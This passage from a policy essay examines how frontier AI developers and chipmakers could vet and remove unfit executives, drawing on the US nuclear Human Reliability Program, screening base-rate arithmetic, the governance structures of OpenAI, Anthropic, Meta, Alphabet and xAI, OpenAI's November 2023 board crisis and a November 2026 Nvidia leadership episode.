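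A contractor that depends on classified work has a strong reason to replace an executive who can't get a clearance, but a frontier developer that earns most of its money from ordinary customers could give up the classified contracts and keep him. Excluding executives from classified information is also designed to protect secrets, and an AI executive can do great harm without seeing any. Even if Larkfield's board kept its founder away from every classified file, he could still use his votes to replace the chief executive.

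### Yearly checks on people who handle nuclear weapons

The Human Reliability Program covers Energy Department staff and contractors with access to nuclear explosives or the most dangerous quantities of nuclear material. They need a high-level security clearance, called a Q clearance, but the department decided this was not enough. Officials who rule on a clearance may not consider what the person's job requires, as the Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2017) explained, but those who conduct the reliability review must. A technician can therefore keep her clearance and still lose her permission to work on weapons. The armed forces run a closely related programme for their own nuclear personnel, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

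The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* requires recertification at least every 12 months. Each year, several people look at the same employee:

- Her supervisor reports any concern from a list that includes deceit, repeated money trouble, heavy drinking, unusual stress and breaches of safety or security procedures.
- A doctor examines her with a description of her actual duties in hand.
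- A psychologist interviews her every year, and also gives her a written test on entry and every third year.
- A security specialist reviews her personnel file.
- A manager considers the supervisor's and doctor's findings together with the results of random drug and alcohol tests.

Some jobs also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a lie detector test. Each site now designates those jobs, according to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*. Between reviews, certified employees must report worrying behaviour in colleagues and themselves. Anyone who takes five days of sick leave in a row must see a programme doctor or psychologist before returning to normal duties.

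A supervisor who reasonably believes that a worker is unreliable must stop that person's work at once, block their access to the material, even under escort, and tell a programme manager within 24 hours. Because the suspension is a precaution, it is not a finding that the worker is unfit, nor in itself a reason to cut their pay. The worker must get written notice within five business days. A report by the Department of Energy's inspector general (2017) had found that the rules then in force did not require prompt written notice of a temporary removal.

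Programme officials then investigate and reinstate her, ask for treatment or another assessment, or recommend revoking her certification. The department's senior manager at the site makes that decision. She has 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge. The judge should rule within 30 days of receiving the transcript, and either side can ask an under secretary to review the ruling. The rule sets no deadline for the hearing or the under secretary's decision, so a contested case could last many months.

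The burden of proof at the hearing is on the employee, who must show that the decision was "clearly erroneous" or that extraordinary circumstances justify taking her back. The judge cannot consider evidence that she has reformed since the decision, and must resolve any doubt against her. A contractor at the Savannah River nuclear site complained that the standard for temporary removal was too subjective. In response, the Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2018) tied such removals to the listed behaviours. That may not restrain officials much, because the last item on the list is any unusual conduct or circumstances that tend to show unreliability.

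The department ran more than 9,000 security reviews a year for the programme around 2007, according to *Personnel Security Program*, an account by the NNSA, the agency that looks after the nuclear arsenal. That passage does not give the number of people who failed. Renewing a Q clearance can be slow. ClearanceJobs reported that reinvestigations were still the department's most time-consuming clearance work in early 2025.

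Even this programme has been at some risk of lapsing. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May, would have made the programme's regulations expire after five years unless the department renewed them. The department withdrew the rule on July 9 after critical comments, but a companion proposal with the same aim remained open, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

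### What a frontier developer could copy

The three systems would treat Larkfield's people very differently.

| System | Founder with 55 percent of the votes | Chief executive | Security chief | Contractor with a password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK finance | Outside it, though separate UK rules vet large shareholders | Regulator approves him | Regulator approves her if it lists her post; otherwise the company certifies her | Company certifies her if the rule counts her as staff |
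| US defence contracting | Outside it, unless the agency counts him as key personnel | Must hold a clearance | Must hold a clearance if she is the facility security officer | Needs a clearance only to see classified material |
| US nuclear programme | Outside it | Outside it, unless officials designate his position | Inside it | Inside it |

The nuclear programme would suit the security chief and the contractor best, because it covers people who can physically reach something dangerous, whoever employs them. Its rule for choosing which jobs to cover is also worth copying. Before adding a job, managers must ask whether tighter controls would make adding it unnecessary, and introduce those controls if practicable. At Larkfield, requiring a second approval for every export of weights might take the contractor's job out of the programme, so she would not need a yearly psychological interview.

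The supervisor's review would not work for a chief executive, because he has no supervisor. Directors see him a few times a year, and at some companies they owe him their seats. A British-style regulator would have to judge him instead, using his statement of responsibilities, his references and the answers he gave his overseers. An independent doctor should do his medical checks and tell the regulator only whether he can do the job. Otherwise, a rival for his post might learn of an illness and use it against him.

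Anthropic's security measures show how a developer can restrict access without judging whether its people are fit. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company announced that access to the model's weights required authorisation from two people. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, which makes a large theft slower and easier to notice. But its security standard at the time aimed to protect only against basic insider risk, and excluded insiders who already had access to systems that process the weights or could request it. At Larkfield, that would exclude the security chief, the contractor and probably the chief executive. Two-person approval limits what any of them can do alone, but someone still has to judge whether the second person is fit.

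### Why a flag should open an inquiry

Any screen for unfit people, such as a test for dark traits, can flag more harmless people than dangerous ones. In a made-up example, 4 of the 400 people in covered positions at frontier developers are unfit. A screen that catches 3 of the 4 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 396 would flag about 20 harmless people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
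|---|---|---|---|
| Unfit | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Fit | 20 | 376 | 396 |
| Total | 23 | 377 | 400 |

Only 3 of the 23 flagged people, about 13 percent, are unfit. If a regulator excluded all 23, it would lose about seven fit people for each unfit one. That makes sense only if leaving an unfit person in place would do at least seven times as much harm as excluding a fit one. Denying all 23 access to model weights might meet that test, since a theft could be catastrophic and a company can usually give an engineer other work. Dismissing 20 competent executives and engineers would be much harder to justify, especially if a rival or a hostile official could arrange for someone to fail the screen.

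Yearly screening makes the problem worse. If errors were independent from year to year, about 90 of the 396 fit people would receive at least one false flag within five years. A company that removed everyone it flagged would lose nearly a quarter of its fit people, and the rest would learn to hide their drinking or debts from the psychologist.

So a flag should open an inquiry, not decide it. The inquiry adds other kinds of evidence, such as access logs, bank records or colleagues' testimony. If a second, independent check were as accurate as the first, it would flag on average 2.25 of the 3 unfit people and 1 of the 20 fit people whom the first had flagged. About 69 percent of those who failed both checks would then be unfit. The gain would be much smaller if the second investigator relied on the same questionnaire, because he would probably repeat the same mistakes. Requiring both flags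 would also let nearly half of the original four unfit people pass, more than the first check alone would.

The nuclear programme suspends people on suspicion without treating the suspension as a finding against them. An AI rule could do the same for engineers. A full suspension of a chief executive might wreck the company, so the interim measure could be narrower. During the inquiry, he would keep his job but could not export weights, approve a release or switch off monitoring without the consent of someone he can't dismiss. The nuclear programme also counts doubt against the employee. That principle is easier to defend for temporary restrictions like these than for a permanent bar.

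One of the 377 people who passed the screen is unfit, which is a reason to keep joint approvals and logs for everyone. Passing lowers the chance that a person is unfit from 1 in 100 to 1 in 377, but it still isn't safe to let them act alone.

### Founders

Vetting works best when it can stop an appointment, but a founder is in place before any rule exists. He may have no past employer who could give a useful reference. He has often chosen the directors who would have to judge him, and his shares may let him replace them. Rejecting a founder can also alarm investors and cause staff to leave, while refusing a new chief executive leaves the company as it was. A board that dismisses a founder may soon have to take him back, as OpenAI's did with Sam Altman in November 2023.

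Rule-makers have often exempted incumbents from new checks. An earlier version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* "grandfathered" in people from two older programmes. This was reasonable because those programmes had also dealt with the reliability of people in such jobs. The founder of an AI company may have passed no comparable check, so a similar exemption would leave the person with the most power out of the vetting.

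The nuclear programme's current rule for jobs it newly covers is a better model. People already in those jobs must sign consent forms and complete the first training immediately or leave the position, and they must finish the other checks quickly. But the rule works because the Energy Department controls the weapons and can lock someone out, whereas nobody at Larkfield could lock out the founder.

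A law for AI could therefore require everyone already in a covered position to apply for approval by a fixed date and prove their fitness as new candidates would. To give a controlling founder a reason to comply, the law could adapt the defence contractors' rule and bar the company from training larger models until the founder passed or gave up control. This penalty would hurt staff and investors who had done nothing wrong, so a government might hesitate to use it against a company it depended on.

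A legislature could reduce that difficulty by requiring the check when a company is about to train its first model above a set amount of computing, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the FRONTIER Act. The founder would then face scrutiny while his company was still small enough for a regulator to refuse him. At companies that have already passed the threshold, a regulator would have to remove any founder it found unfit.

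## Removal by boards, trusts and shareholders

No regulator can yet remove the founder of an AI company for being unfit, so the task falls to the company's own directors. Under American company law, a board can normally dismiss a chief executive at any time, although the company may owe money under the executive's contract. But whoever elects the directors can then replace a board whose decision they dislike. Employees, investors and suppliers can also force a board to back down without having a vote, and OpenAI's directors faced pressure from all three in November 2023.

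At the five best-known American developers, the formal chain of control looks like this:

| Developer | Head | Who can dismiss him | Who chooses those directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Board of OpenAI Group, the company | Board of the OpenAI Foundation, with mostly the same members |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Anthropic's board | A trust chooses the majority, and seven founders in effect choose the rest |
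| Google | Sundar Pichai | Board of Alphabet, Google's parent | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Meta's board | Zuckerberg |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Elon Musk | SpaceX's board | In practice, Musk |

### How 13 percent of the shares becomes 60 percent of the votes

Meta has two main classes of shares. The public buys shares with one vote each, while Zuckerberg's carry ten. He owns about 13 percent of the company. If Meta had 100 shares, his 13 would carry 130 votes and the other 87 would carry one each, giving him 130 of 217 votes, or about 60 percent.

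More generally, a founder who owns a fraction *s* of the company in ten-vote shares has 10*s* / (1 + 9*s*) of the votes. He has a majority once *s* exceeds one eleventh, or about 9.1 percent. A founder with 13 percent could therefore sell nearly a third of his holding and still outvote everyone else combined.

Meta's outside shareholders can complain, but they cannot win a vote without Mark Zuckerberg's support. For years, Meta resisted activists who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

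Meta's directors could still vote to dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then replace them with directors who could reinstate him. A board might try to prevent this by issuing enough new voting shares to leave the founder with a minority of the votes. Directors of the American broadcaster CBS attempted this in 2018 against Shari Redstone, whose family company held about 80 percent of the votes and about 10 percent of the equity. They asked a Delaware court to bar her from interfering until they could act. The judge refused, the two sides settled, and Redstone kept control. The ruling was only preliminary, so a board with strong evidence of danger might do better, but it would have to act before the founder replaced it.

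Page and Brin together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. Pichai owns very little of the company, which makes him the easiest of the five to remove if the two founders agree. If they disagreed, the outside shareholders would decide. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is an employee, and Pichai can dismiss him.

Musk is harder to remove. Even before SpaceX took over xAI, he held most of SpaceX's votes with less than half of its equity. The Straits Times says SpaceX's 2026 stock-market listing concentrated power with him.

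### OpenAI's two boards

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. It appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. This control comes from a special class of shares. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation owned only 26 percent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft.

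The two boards have mostly the same members. At the restructuring, every OpenAI Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, also sat on the company's board. The Foundation later added two business leaders to both boards, and by September 2026 it had appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its own board only. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The campaign group Not For Private Gain warns in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them would be "effectively meaningless".

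The Foundation's board could still decide a close case. Suppose four of the company's nine directors wanted to dismiss Altman and five did not. The four would lose on the company's board, but on the Foundation's board they could join Kolter and Christiano to make six of eleven. If a simple majority is enough, those six could replace some of the company's directors, and the new company board could then vote to dismiss him. Kolter and Christiano attend the company's board meetings but can't vote there, so this is the only way their votes could help remove a chief executive.

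Kolter also chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee cannot dismiss anyone, but it may be the first to learn that an executive has misled the people who review safety. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same condition. Directors who dismissed an executive for deceiving the committee could argue that this rule protected their decision, but the argument would be weaker if they dismissed the executive over an undisclosed investment.

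Shareholders have a limited power to retaliate. Not For Private Gain found that a two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove the company's directors, although shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. At the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company, and employees and other investors held 47 percent. If every share has one vote, a two-thirds vote without the Foundation would have needed Microsoft's shares and about 84 percent of those held by employees and other investors. That vote could have removed three of nine directors, but the Foundation would have chosen the replacements.

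The undertakings let the two attorneys general monitor this structure but give them no power to dismiss Altman. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or surrenders its right to appoint directors. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet California's lawyers twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. But no undertaking specifically requires OpenAI to report that its directors have caught the chief executive lying. Not For Private Gain argues that an attorney general could intervene if the Foundation failed to remove directors who undermined the mission. Such an intervention would require a legal dispute, which would probably be slow.

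Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen took a harsher view, calling the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The 2023 dismissal is a partial counterexample, since the non-profit's directors overruled the company's management, but only for a few days.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

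Anthropic gives most of the power over its board to a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Through a single special share, they elect and can remove the directors who fill a majority of the authorised seats, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before listing its shares in November. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to work through the board:

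1. The trust asks the directors it elected to dismiss him.
2. If they refuse, it removes them and elects others.
3. The new majority votes on the dismissal.

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describes them as experts in AI and ethics. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that by October 2026 the four trustees were a health charity's chief executive, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a physicist. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may matter less in a removal case than in a dispute over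 a model, because judging whether an executive lied to his directors doesn't take much technical knowledge.

An empty seat can undo the trust's majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted seven board seats in early October 2026, before the listing changed the charter. The trust was entitled to fill four, but one of those was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. As chief executive, Amodei could break a tie, so he could have survived a three-to-three vote on his own removal unless another rule kept him from voting. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

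Amodei and six other founders control most other shareholder votes. They own about 10 percent of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), but a company they jointly own holds one share with 50.1 percent of the votes. Ten-vote shares like Zuckerberg's would have given them a similar majority at first, but he loses votes when he sells shares. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic's founders can give away 98 percent of theirs and keep voting control. The special share lapses only after the joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

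Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* explains that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the share. Four founders could therefore use it against Amodei, while nobody at Meta can outvote Zuckerberg. But the share doesn't elect the trust's directors, so the founders can't use it to dismiss Amodei, and they can't on their own stop the trust from getting him dismissed.

When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Loops found no such override in the charter as it stood before the listing, and presumed that it was in the trust agreement, which is not public. On Mowshowitz's reading of the new structure, the founders and employees can overrule the trust together. Employees have a special class of shares for this, with votes that depend almost entirely on how much stock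 they have pledged to charity.

Family ties make removal even harder. Daniela Amodei chairs the board, so the directors would need someone else to run any meeting about removing her brother. She also sits on the committee that nominates directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes the exemption from Nasdaq's independence rules that allows this.

Once the founders' share lapses, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. This would make it harder for shareholders to replace the board, whether for dismissing a chief executive or for protecting one.

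### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three were executives: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The others were policy researcher Helen Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. On Friday November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman on a video call and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned that evening. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, learned of the decision minutes before the public.

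The directors publicly accused Altman only of a lack of candour that had hindered their work, and gave no example. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the decision was a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's finances, safety or security. His statement ruled out most of the reasons employees might have accepted, and the board still did not offer another.

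The directors had named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. By Sunday she was working to bring Altman back. That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. A few hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday employees published a letter demanding that the directors reinstate Altman and resign. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed it. They threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which they said had promised every employee a job. Sutskever signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

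Many of the signatories also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman gave up his seat for the time being and accepted an inquiry into his conduct.

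Toner gave the directors' side more fully in 2024. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. She also accused him of giving inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and of misleading other directors to try to push her off the board. She said each incident could be explained away on its own, but together they left the directors unable to believe what he told them. They kept their plan to remove him secret because they expected him to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out.

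Altman's supporters thought a small, inexperienced board had nearly destroyed a successful company over poor communication. The directors had not accused him of a crime and would not give even senior executives a specific reason for removing him. His defenders also answered some of Toner's examples. OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a modest research preview and did not expect its success, and the company maintained that Altman had no financial interest in the fund. These answers make the two incidents look less serious but do not address the allegation about safety processes.

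The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and reported in March 2024, after dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, finances or the pace of development. WilmerHale found that the previous directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had hurried, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. The public record largely supports the findings about procedure, which makes them easier to accept than the finding about his conduct. Outsiders can't check the rest without the evidence, and the new directors who oversaw the review had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

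In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, Sutskever said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. Most of the screenshots in the dossier he had compiled against Altman came from Murati, and he had not checked some of its claims with the people they concerned. He said he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, and that an inexperienced board had rushed the process. He also described a call that weekend about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. His testimony suggests that the board's suspicion went back further than its statement implied, and that its plans for what came next were improvised.

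### Why legal power wasn't enough

OpenAI's directors had unusually strong legal power. They chose their own successors, so no shareholder could vote them out, and Altman had no shares to use against them. They still lost within five days because OpenAI's value depended on employees who were free to leave and a supplier that was ready to hire them.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much more credible. They could hope to keep working together on Microsoft's payroll, whereas without the offer each would have risked a salary for a boss who might not return. The pending share sale gave them another reason to want the old management back. Each new signature also made it safer for the next person to sign and more awkward to refuse.

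Some employees later told reporters that they had felt pressure to sign and did not want to work at Microsoft, so the threat may have been partly a bluff. But the directors could not know how many people would leave, and by Monday they had lost the support of Sutskever, one of the four who had voted for the dismissal.

Practical pressure can also force out a founder who has legal control. Adam Neumann held a majority of the votes at the office-rental company WeWork in 2019, but he stepped down as chief executive after its planned stock-market listing collapsed. WeWork was running out of money, and its backers wanted him gone. A rich AI developer is less exposed to this kind of financial pressure. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, according to Mowshowitz, before its listing brought in more. It depends more heavily on suppliers, with computing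 commitments to Amazon, Google and others that The Korea Times puts at nearly $900 billion. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, but a board planning to replace the chief executive could not sensibly ignore them.

OpenAI's employees had no formal say in who ran the company in 2023. At Anthropic, if Mowshowitz is right, employees could join the founders in voting to overrule the trust, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's employees did. A vote is more orderly and might stop trustees from making a foolish decision. But a dangerous chief executive who was popular with employees could also use their votes to defeat the trust that was supposed to restrain him.

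### What a board needs before it acts

The events at OpenAI suggest five things that a board should have ready before it votes:

1. **A documented record.** It should rest on original messages and first-hand witnesses, and someone independent should have checked it. OpenAI's directors had plenty of material, but much of it came through one executive, and they had not put the allegations to Altman.
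2. **A prepared successor.** This person must have agreed to take over and to stay even if employees object. Murati changed sides within two days, and Shear had to take over a company that most of its staff were threatening to leave.
3. **Independent counsel.** The lawyers should work for the directors and not for the management. They can interview witnesses and advise on what the board may safely publish. It is not publicly clear how much legal advice OpenAI's directors took beforehand, but they did not commission the kind of inquiry that WilmerHale carried out afterwards.
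4. **A statement it can publish.** It needs at least one specific example that employees and investors can assess. The board should settle the wording in advance with its lawyers and with any witness whose identity the example might reveal. OpenAI's directors had nothing of this kind, and were still refusing to explain themselves after the staff had turned against them.
5. **Prior contact with those who could reverse the decision.** The directors should know what the main supplier, the largest investors and the senior staff will do. OpenAI's board lacked this almost completely. A promise from Thrive to go ahead with the share sale, for example, would have removed one reason to sign the letter.

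Prior contact is the hardest of the five to arrange, because each conversation might alert the chief executive. OpenAI's directors had some reason for secrecy if they were right about how Altman would react, but they kept the plan from almost everyone until it was too late to win anyone over. A board could instead finish the record and choose a successor in secret, then speak to the key supplier and investors in the last few hours before the announcement, with its evidence ready. The plan could still leak, but a leak would do less damage that late. The board should also consider what governments might do, since officials can lobby directors too, as happened at Nvidia in November 2026.

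Suspension would often be easier to defend than immediate dismissal. The board could put the chief executive on paid leave for, say, 30 days, withdraw his access to the models and let outside lawyers question him. It would not have to prove dishonesty on the first day, and employees would know when to expect an answer. But he could spend those weeks rallying support, and Altman's supporters got him reinstated in less than a week. The board would therefore need the same successor and contacts as if it had dismissed him outright.

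A board can reduce the need for secrecy by preparing every year for a change of chief executive, whether or not it suspects anyone. It can keep its own lawyers on retainer and routinely interview possible successors. Directors could also meet large suppliers and senior staff regularly without the chief executive, who would then have no reason to see such a meeting as a sign that the board had turned against him.

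This preparation helps most where the chief executive can't replace the directors, as at OpenAI. At Anthropic, the trust would also have to prepare, since it might need to find new directors before anyone could find a new chief executive. At Meta, a board that did everything on the list could still fail to remove the chief executive, because he can replace the directors.

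## How Nvidia's chief executive lost his post in November 2026

Jensen Huang co-founded the chipmaker Nvidia in 1993 but owns only a few percent of it, and each share carries one vote, so unlike Meta's founder he lacked the votes to protect himself from his board. He left on November 12, 2026, after reports that US officials suspected a woman with whom he had had a relationship of spying for China. Eleven days later, after President Trump pressed for his return, the directors voted unanimously to take him back.

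No authority has publicly found that Jensen Huang gave away secrets or broke the law. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate, he denies that he gave Alice Huang any sensitive or confidential information or believed she was a spy. Alice Huang, who is not related to him, is a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars. China's government calls the espionage claims unfounded, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Reuters could not reach Alice Huang for comment.

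### What a chip supplier's chief executive controls

Nvidia chiefly designs and sells the chips that developers use to train and run their models, and is not a frontier developer itself. It also finances the industry. Huang has backed companies including OpenAI and Anthropic with Nvidia's money, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Mint.

A function test would not have covered Huang, because he had no power over any developer's training runs, releases or weights. Leading developers depend on his company, and his power came from supplying them with chips and money. He also had far more access to the president than most business leaders.

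Governments also have other ways to limit the harm at a chip company. Officials can license chip exports and Nvidia can track the chips, whereas nobody can reliably recover copied model weights. Removing Huang would not have brought back chips that had already reached China. His case is therefore better evidence of how a board and a government treat a powerful executive under suspicion than of what the unsafe head of an AI developer could do.

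### From the first warnings to November 12

Intelligence officials had worried about Megaspeed's links to China since late 2024, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Financial Express (2026). NDTV's *A Chinese Spy, Nvidia's CEO And A Secret Memo* cites New York Times reporting that they later concluded from electronic surveillance that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang to gather information on Nvidia's chief executive. The Times also reported that officials briefed Trump in late 2025. In spring 2026, senior officials received a classified memo about the relationship. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, had overseen its drafting.

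In May, Huang joined Trump on a trip to Beijing. Rubio told the president about the intelligence on the plane, shortly before Huang boarded, according to unnamed sources quoted in *Despite denial, Trump was told on China trip about spying* (Haberman, Swan and colleagues). Trump denies hearing about it then. Asked whether he had seen an intelligence memo, he said it might have come up but "didn't make much of an impact on me", according to *Trump briefed on Jensen Huang spy claim as Nvidia's $25M gift scrutinized* (Mesa, 2026).

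The New York Times published its first report on the relationship on October 29. An Nvidia spokesman replied that Huang's dealings with Alice Huang were ordinary contact with a customer. On November 5, three Republican chairmen of House committees asked Huang to attend a closed-door briefing.

On November 8, Huang admitted an affair in a letter to employees. The same day, Nvidia announced an inquiry by independent directors into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The board said it had confidence in Huang and no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. On November 10, the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm, Wachtell Lipton.

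The next day, the New York Times reported a second relationship, with a senior Nvidia executive who reported to Huang. The Wall Street Journal reported that the board was preparing to remove Huang. On November 12, Nvidia announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the board's first chair.

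Accounts differ on whether Huang resigned or the board removed him. Nvidia called his departure a resignation and gave no reason for it. Bloomberg wrote that he "was ousted", and Financial Express wrote that the board had removed him. The Journal's report most likely means that he resigned because the directors were about to dismiss him, in which case these descriptions could all be fair. The board never had to publish a finding against him, so it had none to withdraw when his supporters began asking for his return.

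### Back after eleven days

The campaign to reinstate Huang began almost at once. An online petition drew more than 180,000 signatures, and Elon Musk supported it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia board not considering Huang's return as CEO, CNBC reports*. On November 16, Trump said he was open to the idea. The next day, Huang wrote on X that he would be honoured to return if the board wanted him. A few hours later, Jones told investors that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO", according to IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'* (2026).

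Six days later, Nvidia announced Huang's reinstatement. The directors said that talks with him had satisfied them about his candour. They were also confident from what senior US officials had told them that his return posed no national security risk. The board's own inquiry was still under way.

Huang told the House that Vice President JD Vance had phoned the board to urge it to take him back, according to the NPR story *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (KIOS, 2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) adds that Vance offered to make officials available to reassure the directors. Trump said he believed his own intervention had been crucial.

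### What officials knew and the board apparently did not

The board apparently learned of the intelligence findings from the press. Its statement of November 8 cited "recent reporting", and Huang later testified that he had not volunteered his affairs to the directors, according to *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*, a Reuters account in The Straits Times. He also says the government never gave him a defensive briefing about Alice Huang, in which counterintelligence officials would have warned him that a foreign service might be targeting him. In October, Nvidia's spokesman had said the government would tell the company if it considered someone a threat to American industry.

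Some members of Congress knew about the FBI's concern before the board did. The FBI had raised it with lawmakers nearly a year before the November crisis, according to CNN's sources, quoted by Antena 3 CNN.

Officials may have had good reasons for secrecy at first. Telling Nvidia could have exposed the surveillance, and a warning to Huang might have reached the woman they were watching. But these reasons are weaker for a silence that lasted a year. The FBI could have given Huang a general warning about approaches from foreign agents, or briefed one independent director who held a clearance. Nvidia may not have had such a director, since Semafor reported that none of its directors had national security experience.

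NDTV Profit's *Jensen Huang Affair Row* gives another explanation, reporting that Trump chose not to act against Huang or distance the administration from Nvidia because he considered the company vital to US financial markets and the AI race with China. Trump has not confirmed this, but he said in November that he did not regret failing to act sooner.

The board could also have asked questions without seeing any intelligence. Commerce Department investigators requested information about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, according to *Jensen Huang Is Back at Nvidia. Major Investigations Still Surround Him*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times. In June, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a list of companies to which Nvidia would not sell. Yet in November 2025, Huang said publicly that the company had found no diversion of its chips to China. He testified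 that he learned of the ban only later and couldn't recall when, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the directors about the ban.

A simple reporting duty would have helped. Cleared staff at defence contractors must report foreign contacts. If Nvidia's board had asked Huang a similar question in writing each year, he would have had to disclose the relationship or give a false answer, and the board could have acted on either without access to the classified memo.

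### Who had the legal power to remove him

Nvidia's bylaws let a majority of directors dismiss an officer with or without cause, so six of the board's eleven votes would have been enough to remove Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to Outlook India's *After Jensen Huang's Exit, Who Holds The Reins At Nvidia?* (2026), citing Reuters. But under the law of Delaware, where Nvidia is incorporated, removing a director generally takes a shareholder vote. Huang resigned as both chief executive and director, giving up a board seat that the other directors could not have taken from him.

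No government body is known to have had the power to dismiss Huang. The Commerce Department could restrict Nvidia's exports, the Justice Department could prosecute crimes, and Congress could question him in public. Security clearance rules apply only to companies with access to classified information, and no agency publicly invoked them against him. Courts and regulators can bar executives for some kinds of misconduct, but nobody had proved that Huang had committed any.

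The government had no formal say over his return either, but it had strong informal influence because Nvidia needs export licences from the administration that was asking for him back. Nada Kakabadse, a professor of corporate governance at Henley Business School, warned that Nvidia had become politically dependent and that a future administration could withdraw its endorsement of Huang (quoted in *Nvidia board's Huang reversal raises doubts about independence, critics say*, The Korea Times, 2026).

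Senator Elizabeth Warren also raised the possibility of corruption, pointing to Nvidia's $25 million donation to Trump's White House ballroom and to Nvidia shares that Trump apparently owned. Huang said he did not know about the shares and did not believe Trump expected anything in return for helping him.

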